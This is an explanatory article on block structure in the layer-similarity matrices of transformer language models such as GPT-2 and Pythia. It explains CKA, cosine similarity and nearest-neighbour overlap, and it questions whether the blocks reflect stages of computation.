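# Blocks of similar layers in trained transformers, and whether they are stages of computation

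## What the blocks are and what they are said to show

A transformer language model, the kind of neural network behind today's chatbots, passes text through a stack of layers to predict what comes next. Each layer produces a large table of numbers that represents the text. When researchers compare these representations between every pair of layers, the layers often fall into a few consecutive groups, called blocks. Representations are similar within a block and dissimilar between blocks. Many readers interpret the blocks as successive stages of computation, such as preparing the words, then processing their meaning, then producing an answer.

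Brown, Godfrey and colleagues (2023) found in *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* that the first three layers of Pythia-6.9B, an openly available 32-layer model, resemble one another, as do the next 28, while the last layer differs from both groups. They also found that similarity declines gradually with the distance between layers. A single set of measurements can contain both this gradual decline and a division into blocks, which are different patterns.

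### The residual stream

A model first cuts its text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a vector for each one, called its embedding. In Pythia-6.9B, each vector has 4,096 numbers. Every layer has two parts. Attention brings information from earlier tokens to the current one, and the MLP (multilayer perceptron, a small network) works on each token separately. Each part adds its output to the token's vector instead of replacing it.

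Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, describe the running total as the residual stream. Write $x_0$ for a token's embedding and $u_k$ for what layer $k$ adds. After layer $\ell$ the stream is

$$x_\ell = x_0 + u_1 + u_2 + \dots + u_\ell$$

and after the last layer a final matrix turns the total into a score for every possible next token. What one layer has added stays in the stream unless a later layer cancels it. Elhage and colleagues saw hints that some components do this kind of clearing up.

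"The representation at layer $\ell$" usually means $x_\ell$, the stream just after that layer's addition. Brown and colleagues measured Pythia at this point, on sequences of 1,024 tokens, so they had a table of 1,024 rows and 4,096 columns for each layer. For BERT, an older model in the same paper, they used each layer's output before the addition, because they did not immediately see how to extract the sum.

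The choice matters because $x_{10}$ and $x_{11}$ differ only by $u_{11}$, so they can be almost identical even if layer 11 does something that no other layer does. If $u_{11}$ is a tenth as long as $x_{10}$ and at right angles to it, the cosine similarity between $x_{10}$ and $x_{11}$ (the cosine of the angle between them, 1 when they point the same way) is still 0.995. Comparing streams shows how far the total has moved, and a small movement may or may not matter to the prediction.

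### Reading a similarity matrix

A similarity matrix for Pythia-6.9B has 32 rows and 32 columns, and entry $(i, j)$ is the similarity between the representations at layers $i$ and $j$. Brown and colleagues measured similarity with centered kernel alignment (CKA), a score that is high when two layers arrange the same tokens in the same pattern of relative positions. The matrix is symmetric and every layer matches itself perfectly, which leaves 496 distinct pairs. Researchers usually draw such a matrix as a heatmap, with the layers ordered from input to output along both axes and brighter colours for higher similarity.

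A block appears as a bright square on the diagonal. The boundary between two blocks is where the corners of their squares meet. Pythia-6.9B has a square covering three layers, another covering 28, and a single cell for the last layer, which is unlike the rest. A bright rectangle away from the diagonal means that two separated runs of layers resemble each other. If similarity merely fades with distance, the diagram shows a bright band along the diagonal and no squares.

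The two patterns are easier to confuse than they sound. In one imaginary six-layer model, similarity drops by 0.1 for every layer of distance. In another, layers 1 to 3 and layers 4 to 6 form two blocks, and similarity is 0.95 between layers in the same block and 0.5 between layers in different blocks.

| Pair of layers | Steady fade | Two blocks |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 0.90 | 0.95 |
| 1 and 3 | 0.80 | 0.95 |
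| 3 and 4 | 0.90 | 0.50 |
| 1 and 6 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

The average similarity between neighbouring layers is 0.90 in one and 0.86 in the other, and the two ends of the stack are equally dissimilar in both. Layers 3 and 4, one step apart, are less similar than layers 1 and 3, two steps apart, which reveals the blocks because distance alone cannot produce that pattern. The colours in a plot can hide blocks or make them appear where there are none. On a scale from 0.9 to 1, a slight dip in similarity looks large, so it is worth checking the colour bar before interpreting the squares.

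### GPT-2 and Pythia

Papers on this subject often use two families of small, open models. One is GPT-2, which OpenAI released in steps during 2019. Its four sizes range from 124 million parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) to about 1.5 billion. From smallest to largest, they have 12, 24, 36 and 48 layers.

Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2023) built the *Pythia* family of models specifically for research. It has eight sizes, from 70 million parameters and 6 layers to 12 billion parameters and 36 layers. Each size comes in two versions, one trained on the Pile, a public collection of English text, and one trained on a copy of the Pile without near-duplicates. Brown and colleagues used the second version. Within each version, all the sizes were trained on the same data in the same order, and the team saved 154 snapshots of every model, including one from before training began.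 GPT-2 is available only as a finished model, but Pythia's snapshots let researchers check whether the blocks exist in the untrained network and, if not, when they appear.

Depth does not rise steadily with size in Pythia. The 410-million-parameter model has 24 layers, the 1-billion model has 16, and the 2.8- and 6.9-billion models both have 32. The same layer number can therefore mark different relative depths in heatmaps of different models; layer 12, for example, is halfway up the 410-million model but three quarters of the way up the 1-billion model.

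The two families also differ inside the layer. Leaving out normalisation, and writing $A$ for attention and $M$ for the MLP, a GPT-2 layer computes

$$h = x + A(x), \qquad x' = h + M(h)$$

and a Pythia layer computes

$$x' = x + A(x) + M(x).$$

In each GPT-2 layer, the MLP's input includes what attention has just added. Pythia runs the two in parallel, so attention's output reaches an MLP only in the next layer. Biderman and colleagues chose this design because it makes training more efficient and had become common in the largest models, and they found that it didn't hurt performance even in small models. The same computation might need an extra layer in Pythia, so a boundary that falls one layer later there than in GPT-2 is weak evidence of any deeper difference.

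### Where the term came from

The idea of a "block structure" comes from research on image recognition. Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, proposed CKA for comparing layers and tested it on networks that classify small images. When they made one network eight times as deep by repeating its layers, more than half of the network was very similar to the last layer. As a separate check, they trained a simple classifier on each layer's representation. Its accuracy stopped improving less than halfway through the network, so the later layers did not refine the representation further. They also found a grid pattern in ResNets, image networks that keep a running sum much as transformers do. The pattern came from the architecture, because representations taken just after an addition resembled one another, while those taken between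 additions did not.

A year later, *Do Wide and Deep Networks Learn the Same Things?* (Nguyen, Raghu and Kornblith, 2020) gave the name "block structure" to a large bright square that emerged in ResNets when the network was big relative to its training data. Nguyen and colleagues linked the square to one dominant direction of variation that persists from layer to layer, and they could delete some of the layers inside it with little loss of accuracy. The original block was thus a sign of redundancy. It was typically one big square late in the network, and they did not present it as a sequence of different jobs. Brown and colleagues described the Pythia-6.9B pattern as reminiscent of this block structure, but the interpretation of blocks as stages comes from other work and needs separate evidence.

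### Three claims

Discussions of these matrices tend to merge three claims: that neighbouring layers are similar, that the layers form discrete blocks, and that the blocks are stages of processing.

Similarity between neighbouring layers is the easiest to establish, because it requires only the entries beside the diagonal. The running sum makes high values there likely from the start but doesn't guarantee them, since a layer can add something large compared with what is already in the stream. *Trajectory Geometry of Transformer Representations Across Layers* (2026) reports a cosine similarity for each layer of GPT-2, and the values are only 0.35 to 0.55 in the first quarter of the model, against 0.70 to 0.85 in the middle half. With random embeddings the values stay above 0.92 throughout, so training evidently makes a difference. The paper calls the result a three-phase computational structure.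 That conclusion is premature, because the first "phase" is a run of layers where the representation changes quickly, which is close to the opposite of a block, and because the paper puts the boundaries at one quarter and three quarters of the depth for every model.

Showing that blocks are discrete requires the whole similarity matrix and a drop in similarity at the boundary that distance between layers does not explain. It also requires a null model, a simple process without stages, to see what pattern would appear anyway. The boundary should stay roughly where it is when the texts or the similarity score change. Counting similar pairs is no substitute for these tests. *Beyond Adjacent Layers* (Usama and Jung, 2026) computed CKA matrices for thirteen newer models of 1.6 to 14 billion parameters and counted the pairs that score 0.8 or more. It found 3.6 to 15.9 times as many among non-adjacent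 layers as among adjacent ones, and concluded that similarity at a distance is far more common than similarity between neighbours.

But a model has many more non-adjacent pairs than adjacent ones. SmolLM3-3B has the highest ratio, and its 36 layers make 35 adjacent pairs and 595 others. All 35 adjacent pairs pass the threshold, and so do 555 of the others, so nearly the whole heatmap is one bright square at that threshold. In Qwen2.5-7B, 26 of 27 adjacent pairs pass but only 125 of the 351 others do, so adjacent layers in that model are much more likely to pass than non-adjacent ones.

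The claim that the blocks are stages is about function, which a similarity score does not measure. CKA compares how the tokens lie relative to one another at two depths, not what later layers do with them. *Understanding Performance Collapse in Layer-Pruned Large Language Models via Decision Representation Transitions* (2026) reports that a model's performance on a set of science questions collapsed when half its layers were removed, even though the remaining layers still closely matched the deep layers of the intact model by CKA. Evidence for stages therefore has to come either from an independent sign of what the layers are doing that changes at the same boundaries, or from experiments that delete, swap or replace layers and record what breaks.

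Usama and Jung are the most open about treating similarity between layers as shared function. They say their matrices show three functional phases, an early one for embedding, a large middle one and a late one for output. In Qwen2.5-7B, however, they report that layers 0 to 2 and layers 19 to 27 belong to a single community. Treating similarity as shared function would therefore make embedding and output the same phase. Without that assumption, the matrix gives no reason to call any of the groups functional.

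Lad, Lee and colleagues (2024) are more careful in *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*. They too move from CKA blocks to stages within a few sentences, but they add other evidence, including the effects of deleting and swapping layers, and present their four stages as a hypothesis with approximate boundaries. They also allow that several stages may share one layer, in which case no block would correspond to a single stage. Pythia-6.9B, one of the models they studied, has three groups of layers in the matrix of Brown and colleagues, so the groups do not match the four stages one to one.

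### What depends on the answer

People who study or modify a model's internals usually have to pick layers, and blocks look like a principled way to choose them. How meaningful the blocks need to be depends on the task.

Similarity between neighbouring layers is enough for some uses. A sparse autoencoder is a tool that breaks a representation into a small number of more interpretable features, and researchers normally train one per layer, which takes a lot of computation. Ghilardi, Belotti and colleagues (2024), in *Group-SAE*, grouped similar neighbouring layers in three small Pythia models and trained one autoencoder per group, which cut the computation needed for training by up to half. They left the last layer out of the groups because its errors followed a different pattern. Grouping layers by measured similarity had little advantage in these models over using evenly spaced groups. In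 Pythia-160M the autoencoders left 10.8% of the variance unexplained with the measured groups and 11.4% with the even ones, but the even groups disturbed the model's predictions less (a 5.4% rise in loss against 6.0%). In the two larger models the measured groups did slightly better on both measures.

Probing, which means training a small classifier to read some property from a layer, can also give similar results across many layers. In *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions Within and Across Language Models?* (2026), probe quality varied by at most 0.04 between layers from three eighths of the depth upward, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Steering, which means editing the stream at one layer to change the output, can work best at a different layer from probing. *Read-Best Is Not Steer-Best* (2026) found, in three models that handle several kinds of input, that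 the best layer for steering always lay between 48% and 74% of the depth, while the best layer for probing ranged from 29% to the very top. In one of the three, MiniCPM, the best layer was 10 for probing and 19 for steering. Layers that are equally good for probing may therefore differ greatly in how well they work for steering.

Removing layers to reduce the computing resources a model needs relies most heavily on the blocks, because it assumes that similar layers can replace one another. *Rethinking Layer Relevance in Large Language Models Beyond Cosine Similarity* (2026) ranked layers by how much accuracy fell without them. With 22% of the layers removed on this basis, accuracy on HellaSwag, a test of commonsense sentence completion, stayed above 75% and fell less than with a ranking by cosine similarity.

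Usama and Jung's own experiments also suggest that the layers in a group are not equivalent. They sorted layers into groups that they call functionally equivalent, kept one layer from each, and retrained briefly. Their method beat a standard alternative on twelve of thirteen models, so the groups have some use. But if the layers in a group were equivalent, it would hardly matter which one was kept. In LLaMA-3.1-8B, keeping the layer that changes its input most gave a perplexity (a measure of prediction error, lower is better) of 35, while keeping the layer most similar to the rest of its group gave 450.

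## Measuring how similar two layers are

To make a similarity matrix, researchers run a model on text and record the residual stream after every layer. They stack each layer's token vectors into a table with one row per token, then compute a similarity score for every pair of tables. For Pythia-6.9B, Brown and colleagues packed documents from the Pile into 1,024-token sequences. They scored every pair of layers on each sequence separately, then averaged the scores over 1,000 sequences, or about a million tokens.

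Papers on transformers mostly measure how similar two layers are with cosine similarity, CKA, or the overlap between each token's nearest neighbours. The same change from one layer to the next can leave one score unchanged and reduce another to zero, so it matters which score a heatmap shows.

### Cosine similarity

Write $x_i$ and $y_i$ for the vectors of token $i$ at two layers. The per-token cosine similarity of the layers is the average over all $n$ tokens:

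$$S_{\cos}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{x_i\cdot y_i}{\lVert x_i\rVert\,\lVert y_i\rVert}$$

Changing a vector's length, for example by doubling it, doesn't affect the score, but rotating the vector does. If a layer turned every vector by 90 degrees in the same plane, the score would fall to 0, even though the tokens would keep their positions relative to one another.

A vector shared by all tokens can dominate this score. Suppose a token's vector is (1, 0) at one layer and (0, 1) at the next, so the cosine is 0. Adding (10, 0) to every token's vector at both layers gives (11, 0) and (10, 1), whose cosine is 0.995. Centering removes the shared part by subtracting each layer's average vector from all its tokens. *Tracing Representation Progression* (Jiang, Zhou and Zhu, 2024) centers the data before taking cosines, but the formula doesn't require it. Two cosine heatmaps of the same model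 can look quite different if only one of them uses centered data.

### Centered kernel alignment

CKA compares the relations between tokens. Let $X$ and $Y$ be the tables for two layers, each with $n$ rows. The first step is to compute the Gram matrices

$$K=XX^\top,\qquad L=YY^\top.$$

Entry $(i,j)$ of $K$ is the dot product of tokens $i$ and $j$ at the first layer, which is large when both vectors are long and point in similar directions. Multiplying by the centering matrix $H=I-\frac{1}{n}\mathbf 1\mathbf 1^\top$ on both sides has the same effect as subtracting the average vector from every token beforehand. Linear CKA is then

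$$\mathrm{CKA}(X,Y)=\frac{\sum_{i,j}(HKH)_{ij}(HLH)_{ij}}{\sqrt{\sum_{i,j}(HKH)_{ij}^2}\;\sqrt{\sum_{i,j}(HLH)_{ij}^2}}.$$

This is itself a cosine, between two Gram matrices written out as long lists of numbers. Up to a constant, the numerator is the Hilbert–Schmidt independence criterion (HSIC), a measure of statistical dependence, so papers often write the same formula as

$$\mathrm{CKA}=\frac{\mathrm{HSIC}(K,L)}{\sqrt{\mathrm{HSIC}(K,K)\,\mathrm{HSIC}(L,L)}}.$$

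The result lies between 0 and 1. It stays the same if one layer's vectors all rotate together, grow by the same factor or shift by the same amount, but changes if a layer stretches some directions more than others. *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* argues for keeping that sensitivity because a score that ignores every invertible linear transformation, stretching included, is the same for any two representations whose width is at least the number of data points, provided the points are linearly independent. The tables that Brown and colleagues compared had four times as many columns as rows, so canonical correlation analysis, an older score of this kind, would have been useless on them.

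CKA is sensitive to large directions at the expense of small ones, as an equivalent formula shows:

$$\mathrm{CKA}=\frac{\sum_{a,b}\lambda^X_a\lambda^Y_b\,\langle u^X_a,u^Y_b\rangle^2}{\sqrt{\sum_a(\lambda^X_a)^2}\sqrt{\sum_b(\lambda^Y_b)^2}}$$

Here $\lambda^X_a$ is the variance along the $a$-th principal component of $X$, and $u^X_a$ is the pattern of that component across the tokens. Suppose two layers share a first component that holds 90% of the variance in each, and the other 10% lies along a single component that is uncorrelated between the two layers. Their CKA is 0.81/0.82, or about 0.99, even though the 10% that differs can carry a lot of information that later layers use.

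### An example by hand

Let layer $X$ put four tokens at (1, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1). Their average is already zero, so centering changes nothing. The Gram matrix is

$$K=\begin{pmatrix}1&-1&0&0\\-1&1&0&0\\0&0&1&-1\\0&0&-1&1\end{pmatrix}$$

and its squared entries add up to 8.

Turning the four points by 90 degrees and doubling their distance from the origin moves them to (0, 2), (0, −2), (−2, 0) and (2, 0). This quadruples every dot product between tokens, so the new Gram matrix is $4K$ and CKA is $(4\cdot 8)/(\sqrt 8\cdot 4\sqrt 8)=1$. But each token's new vector is at right angles to its old one, so the cosine between them is 0.

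The second comparison starts from $X$ again and moves the last two tokens to the origin. The Gram matrix is then zero except for four entries of size 1 in the top left corner. The sum of its entrywise products with $K$ is 4, so CKA is $4/(\sqrt 8\cdot\sqrt 4)\approx 0.71$. Cosine is undefined for the two tokens at the origin. If they are instead shrunk to a tenth of their original length, CKA is still about 0.71, but every token's cosine is exactly 1.

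Cosine similarity can therefore be low while CKA is high when all the token vectors rotate together. The reverse can happen when some token vectors grow or shrink relative to the rest.

### Few tokens and many features

The formula above has a known flaw. With more features than tokens, it gives high scores to data that have nothing to do with each other. Murphy, Zylberberg and Fyshe (2024), in *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks*, compared a table of random numbers, 1,024 by 1,024, with other random tables of up to 250,000 columns, and found that plain CKA climbed as the columns increased. They also quote an approximation for the score of unrelated random tables. For two tables with $P$ columns and $N$ rows each, it reduces to

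$$\mathrm{CKA}\approx\frac{P}{P+N+1}.$$

With 4,096 features, this is 0.80 for 1,024 tokens and 0.04 for 100,000 tokens. A heatmap of plain CKA on a short text can therefore show high similarity everywhere, even if the layers are unrelated.

Real activations probably have a lower floor than random numbers of the same width, because their variance is concentrated in fewer directions, which gives them a lower effective dimension. *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) ties the floor to effective dimension rather than width. In its tests, reducing every model's activations to 128 principal components made little difference to how chance-corrected CKA varied with model size across BLOOMZ, a family of multilingual language models.

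The usual remedy is an unbiased estimator of HSIC. The diagonal of a Gram matrix holds each token's squared length, which is positive at every layer and pushes the plain score up. Write $\tilde K$ and $\tilde L$ for the two Gram matrices with zeros on the diagonal. Then

$$\mathrm{HSIC}_1(K,L)=\frac{1}{n(n-3)}\left[\operatorname{tr}(\tilde K\tilde L)+\frac{(\mathbf 1^\top\tilde K\mathbf 1)(\mathbf 1^\top\tilde L\mathbf 1)}{(n-1)(n-2)}-\frac{2}{n-2}\,\mathbf 1^\top\tilde K\tilde L\mathbf 1\right].$$

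In the experiment with random tables, CKA computed this way stayed near zero regardless of the number of columns. It can fall slightly below zero, since its range is −1 to 1. It also needs a reasonable number of tokens. In the four-token example, it returns 1 for both the flattened layer and the turned one, so that example can't be used to test an implementation.

Nguyen and colleagues used the estimator to compute CKA in batches, because the activations for a whole dataset rarely fit in memory. For batches $b$ with Gram matrices $K_b$ and $L_b$, they add up the parts before dividing:

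$$\mathrm{CKA}=\frac{\sum_b\mathrm{HSIC}_1(K_b,L_b)}{\sqrt{\sum_b\mathrm{HSIC}_1(K_b,K_b)}\;\sqrt{\sum_b\mathrm{HSIC}_1(L_b,L_b)}}$$

Brown and colleagues used the same estimator, but their appendix prints the denominator without the square roots. As printed, the score depends on the scale of the vectors. Doubling one layer's vectors multiplies the numerator by 4 and the denominator by 16. This is almost certainly a misprint, because the formula in their main text is correct and the appendix relies on a layer scoring 1 against itself. *Anatomy of Catastrophic Forgetting* (2020) contains an equivalent error. The appendix by Brown and colleagues also omits a division by $n$ from the centering step, so as printed it subtracts the sum of the token vectors instead of their mean. This doesn't affect the score, because subtracting the same vector from every token leaves $\mathrm{HSIC}_1$ unchanged.

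The two papers differ in how they average. Brown and colleagues computed a score for each sequence and averaged the scores. For example, if one sequence has HSIC values of 0.9 between the layers and 1 for each layer with itself, and another has 10 and 100, their scores are 0.9 and 0.1, which average to 0.5. Summing the HSIC values across sequences before dividing gives 10.9/101, or 0.11, because the sequence with larger activations counts for far more. The average of per-sequence scores is less affected by a few unusual sequences, but it isn't an estimate of CKA over the whole dataset.

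When each batch is a single sequence, neither method compares tokens from different sequences. Nguyen and colleagues drew 256 images at random for each batch, which let them prove that their result converges to the score for the full dataset. That proof doesn't apply to neighbouring tokens in a text, because they are not a random sample. If two layers differed mainly in how they separate one kind of text from another, the matrix for Pythia-6.9B might barely show it.

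### Nearest-neighbour overlap

Neighbour overlap depends only on which tokens are close together. For each token, one finds the $k$ closest other tokens at one layer and at the other, and counts how many appear in both lists:

$$S_{\mathrm{kNN}}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{\lvert N_k(x_i)\cap N_k(y_i)\rvert}{k}$$

$N_k(x_i)$ is the set of the $k$ nearest neighbours of token $i$. With $k=8$, a token that has six of the same neighbours in both layers contributes 0.75. Rotating, uniformly scaling or shifting a layer's activations doesn't change the score, because the order of the distances stays the same.

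Unrelated representations score close to zero. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) show in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that their expected overlap is $k/(n-1)$, whatever their width, which is 0.008 for 8 neighbours among 1,024 tokens. But the score doesn't measure how tokens are arranged at larger scales. If a layer pushes two tight clusters of tokens far apart, every token keeps the same neighbours and the overlap stays at 1.

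Some variants fall between CKA and neighbour overlap. *RL's Razor* (2025) gives the formula for one, CKNNA, which computes CKA only over pairs of tokens that are near neighbours at both layers. If every pair qualifies, CKNNA is the same as ordinary CKA. The table shows how the three basic scores respond when only one layer's vectors change.

| Change to one layer | Cosine, uncentred | Linear CKA | Neighbour overlap |
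|---|---|---|---|
| Turn all tokens together | changes | same | same |
| Enlarge all tokens equally | same | same | same |
| Add one vector to every token | changes | same | same |
| Rescale each token differently | same | changes | can change |
| Move tight clusters further apart | can change | can change | same |

### Choices made before scoring

Where in the layer researchers record the vectors can matter as much as which similarity score they use. *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* compared ten small translation transformers that differed only in their random starting point. For each attention or MLP step in one network, it found the most similar step in another and checked whether the two corresponded. Linear CKA matched the steps correctly 95.6% of the time with vectors recorded after the rescaling just before attention or the MLP, but 73.6% of the time with vectors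 from the residual stream. Vectors recorded straight from attention or the MLP, before being added to the residual stream, produced a checkerboard pattern of similarity scores, because attention steps resembled other attention steps and MLP steps resembled other MLP steps.

*Transferring an analysis of human brain organization to language models* (2026) records activations at eleven points inside each layer, including the inputs and outputs of attention and the MLP, but not the residual stream itself. A 32-layer model therefore gives a similarity matrix with 352 rows. Any squares in that matrix are not comparable with squares in a matrix computed from residual streams, even though both use linear CKA.

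The choice of what to record also includes whether to record before or after normalisation. In Pythia and GPT-2, attention and the MLP take as input a copy of the residual stream in which every token's vector has been rescaled to a similar length. CKA is affected by differences in vector length. Recording the normalised copy reduces those differences, while recording the stream itself keeps them, so a few long vectors count for more in the score than in the next layer's normalised input.

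Researchers must also decide what counts as one data point. Brown and colleagues used tokens and noted that they had not tried whole sequences, which would have made the problem of too few rows much worse. Joining 1,024 vectors of 4,096 numbers gives a single row of about 4.2 million numbers, and for 1,000 such rows the approximation above puts the plain score of random data at 0.9998. Two recent papers that compare different models reduce each text to one vector instead. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) keeps only the last token of the input, and *Ventriloquist LLMs* (2026) pools the vectors of the whole text. Both methods are reasonable for comparing how models represent a text, but they discard a lot of information that is useful for comparing layers, because two layers can treat individual words very differently and still have similar averages.

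Leaving out the first token has little effect on average cosine similarity, since dropping one token out of 1,024 can change the average by no more than 0.002. It can change CKA greatly, because the first token often has an extremely long vector, and a few such vectors can almost entirely determine the score. Brown and colleagues kept all 1,024 positions in every sequence.

### Where the scores disagree

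Jiang and colleagues argue that cosine similarity and CKA give the same matrix in practice for transformers, in which case cosine similarity, the simpler score, is enough. All layers have the same width, so cosine similarity is always defined. Each layer adds to a running sum, so the representation has little opportunity to rotate. CKA's main advantage, that it ignores rotation, would then be unnecessary.

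They tested the idea on DeiT-S, a 12-layer transformer that classifies images, and found that cosine similarity to the last layer rose along with CKA. They also trained a nine-layer network without attention to recognise handwritten digits. CKA diverged from both cosine similarity and the accuracy of the classifier at each layer when each layer replaced the previous representation, but the scores agreed when the layers added to a running sum.

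The experiment with digits is good evidence that running sums limit rotation, but it doesn't settle the question for blocks. The DeiT-S comparison only compared each layer with the last, using one vector per image, whereas a block is a pattern across all pairs of layers. Rotation is also only one reason the scores can differ. In the example worked by hand, shrinking two of the four tokens lowered CKA to 0.71 without any rotation, and a running sum doesn't prevent such shrinking.

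Dorszewski, Jacobsen and colleagues (2025), in *How Redundant Is the Transformer Stack in Speech Representation Models?*, compared all pairs of layers in the same four speech transformers, which have 12 or 24 layers each. They used centred cosine similarity, linear CKA and the overlap of eight nearest neighbours. All three scores showed two blocks, but the blocks were more distinct with CKA and neighbour overlap than with cosine similarity, and neighbour overlap also showed more detail inside them. They take this as a sign that CKA and neighbour overlap are more accurate. They may be right, but a measure that shows more distinct blocks is not necessarily more accurate. Nguyen, Raghu and Kornblith (2022), in *On the Origins of the Block Structure Phenomenon in Neural Network Representations*, found that in image networks linear CKA produced particularly strong blocks compared with versions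 of CKA that measure similarity between data points differently.

Linear CKA has not proved to be the best similarity score for transformers. Its reputation comes largely from small image networks, where it matched corresponding layers 99.3% of the time, compared with 15.1% for the best variant of canonical correlation analysis. In the same test on translation transformers, using vectors from the residual stream, linear CKA scored 73.6% and ranked ninth out of ten scores. Canonical correlation analysis reached 95.2%, helped by having over 75,000 tokens, and a version of CKA that gives more weight to short distances reached 98.1%.

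Most recent comparisons of similarity scores on language models concern similarity between different models, so they bear on layers only indirectly. They disagree about how much the choice of score matters. *Representational Similarity and Model Behavior in Multi-Agent Interaction* (2026) found consistent trends across four variants of CKA, though these all belong to one family of scores. *Differential syntactic and semantic encoding in LLMs* (2026) preferred a score based on neighbours because linear CKA had given very weak signals in high dimensions. Gröger and colleagues corrected several scores for chance by repeatedly shuffling the rows of one table, rescoring each time, and counting only similarity above what the shuffled data produced. After the correction, an apparent trend for larger models to become more alike largely disappeared under scores such as CKA, but the agreement between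 neighbours remained.

Shuffling is also a useful way to check how much similarity in a layer matrix would arise by chance, but it is a weak test of blocks. The residual stream carries earlier totals forward, so almost any two layers of one model will be more similar than shuffled data, whether or not a boundary separates them.

Computing several scores from the same recorded vectors is more informative. *When Does Depth Help?* (2026) computes both linear CKA and per-token cosine for models that make predictions from tables of data. If cosine drops at a boundary and CKA doesn't, the representation has probably rotated or shifted as a whole. A drop in CKA alone suggests that token vectors have changed length relative to one another, or that a large shared vector is keeping an uncentred cosine high.

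## What the similarity matrices of GPT-2, Pythia and other transformers show

In 2023, Brown and colleagues used CKA to compare layers within and between seven Pythia models, from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They knew of no earlier work that had used CKA to study how a language model's layers change with model size. They reported the scores only as heatmaps and picked out the groups of layers by eye.

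The paper's three groups in Pythia-6.9B (the first three layers, the next 28 and the last one) put the boundaries at 9% and 97% of the depth. Of the 496 pairs of layers, 378 lie inside the middle block, so in about three quarters of the heatmap, similarity falls continuously as layers get further apart. The paper states that similarity falls as layers get closer together, which must be a slip, since it would make neighbouring layers the least alike.

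### Similarity and model size

Across the four smallest models, Brown and colleagues found that the layers within a model became more similar to one another as size increased to 1 billion parameters. In *Residual Stream Analysis with Multi-Layer SAEs*, Lawson, Farnik and colleagues (2024) found the same trend for neighbouring layers in the Pythia models. They measured the mean cosine similarity between each layer and the next over 10 million tokens, after subtracting each layer's average vector.

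It isn't clear what causes the trend. Brown and colleagues point out that width and depth both change with size in Pythia, and that larger models also predict text better, so similarity might track prediction error rather than size. Added depth would be the simplest explanation, since one layer out of 24 can do a smaller share of the computation than one out of 6, but it can't account for the last step, from 410 million parameters to 1 billion, because the larger model has fewer layers and is twice as wide.

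Layers with similar vectors can also differ considerably. Lawson and colleagues trained a single sparse autoencoder on the streams of all layers together. Since the stream keeps whatever a layer adds, they expected a feature to become active at some layer and stay active. On a single prompt, however, many features were active at only one layer, and the layer could differ from token to token. For a single token, the variance of the layers at which a feature was active was only about 1% to 10% of the variance over all tokens. The autoencoder may account for part of this, because it kept only the 32 strongest features for each vector, so a small change in the vector could drop a feature from that set.

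In a test that bears more directly on boundaries, the same team trained a separate autoencoder on each layer of three small Pythia models and measured how well it reconstructed the vectors of the other layers. In the 410-million-parameter model, the errors changed sharply between the autoencoders trained on layers 4 and 5, about a fifth of the way up. An autoencoder depends on the directions in which a layer's vectors vary, so this change suggests a boundary without relying on CKA. However, the evidence comes from only one model, and the team mentions it in passing.

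### The odd case of Pythia-2.8B

Pythia-1B, Pythia-1.4B and Pythia-6.9B all begin with a block of three layers, but Brown and colleagues found a first block of only two in Pythia-2.8B. Its middle layers also have low CKA with the middle layers of the other three models, which resemble one another. One would not expect this from the family's benchmark performance, which improves steadily with size.

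They suggest that the cause may be the size of the attention heads. Each layer has several heads, and each head works with short vectors. These vectors have 80 numbers in Pythia-2.8B, compared with 256 in the 1-billion-parameter model and 128 in the 1.4- and 6.9-billion-parameter models. The part of each vector that encodes a token's position is also smaller, with 20 numbers in Pythia-2.8B, 64 in the 1-billion model and 32 in the other two.

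This is a guess based on one unusual model, and the head sizes listed in the paper give some reason to doubt it. The three smallest Pythia models have even smaller heads, of 64 numbers, so if head size is the cause, they should differ from the larger models at least as much. The published comparisons between models don't include them. If the 2.8-billion-parameter model trained on the Pile with its duplicates also had the two-layer block and the unusual middle, the architecture would be a more likely cause than an accident of one training run.

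Pythia-2.8B's low similarity to the other models means that, as measured by CKA, its middle layers arrange tokens differently from theirs. It could still have blocks of its own. A few extremely long token vectors could produce this difference even if the other tokens were arranged in much the same way.

### Comparing layers of different models

A similarity matrix can also compare two models, with the layers of one as rows and the layers of the other as columns. This matrix need not be square and has no diagonal of perfect scores, but blocks can still appear as bright rectangles. Brown and colleagues found such blocks when they compared Pythia-6.9B with smaller Pythia models. The early layers of one model resembled the early layers of the other, and the middle layers of the 1- and 1.4-billion-parameter models resembled those of the 6.9-billion-parameter model. The blocks are therefore not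 specific to one set of trained weights, although all these models learned from the same data in the same order.

They offer "detokenization" as a plausible reason for the similarity of the early layers. On this account, the first layers of every model join awkward word pieces into more useful units, for example by recognising compound words. This may well happen, but high CKA would probably appear without it. All Pythia models divide text into the same tokens, and a token that occurs twice in a text gets the same embedding both times. Suppose that 1% of the pairs of tokens in a text are repeats, and that two models have unrelated random embeddings with 4,096 numbers and length 1. The dot product is then 1 for a repeat and close to 0 for any other pair, with a variance of about 1/4096. Ignoring the small effect of centering, the similarity between the two sets of embeddings is

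$$\mathrm{CKA}\approx\frac{0.01}{0.01+1/4096}\approx 0.98.$$

Two models that have learned nothing would therefore look almost identical in their earliest layers. Each layer moves the residual stream further from the embeddings, but much of this shared pattern could remain after two or three layers.

A similarity matrix comparing two models can show a block pattern or a diagonal pattern, in which each layer is most similar to the layer at the same relative depth in the other model. Christopher Wolfram and Aaron Schein report similar activations at similar depths across different language models, and *StructLens* (Sakajo, Hudi and colleagues, 2026) borrows a neighbour-based score from their work. The two patterns can occur together. If the middle layers form a block but similarity fades within it as layers get further apart in depth, the best match for each layer can follow the diagonal even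 though similarity is high throughout the block. A strong diagonal shows that the models change in the same order, but not that either of them changes in steps.

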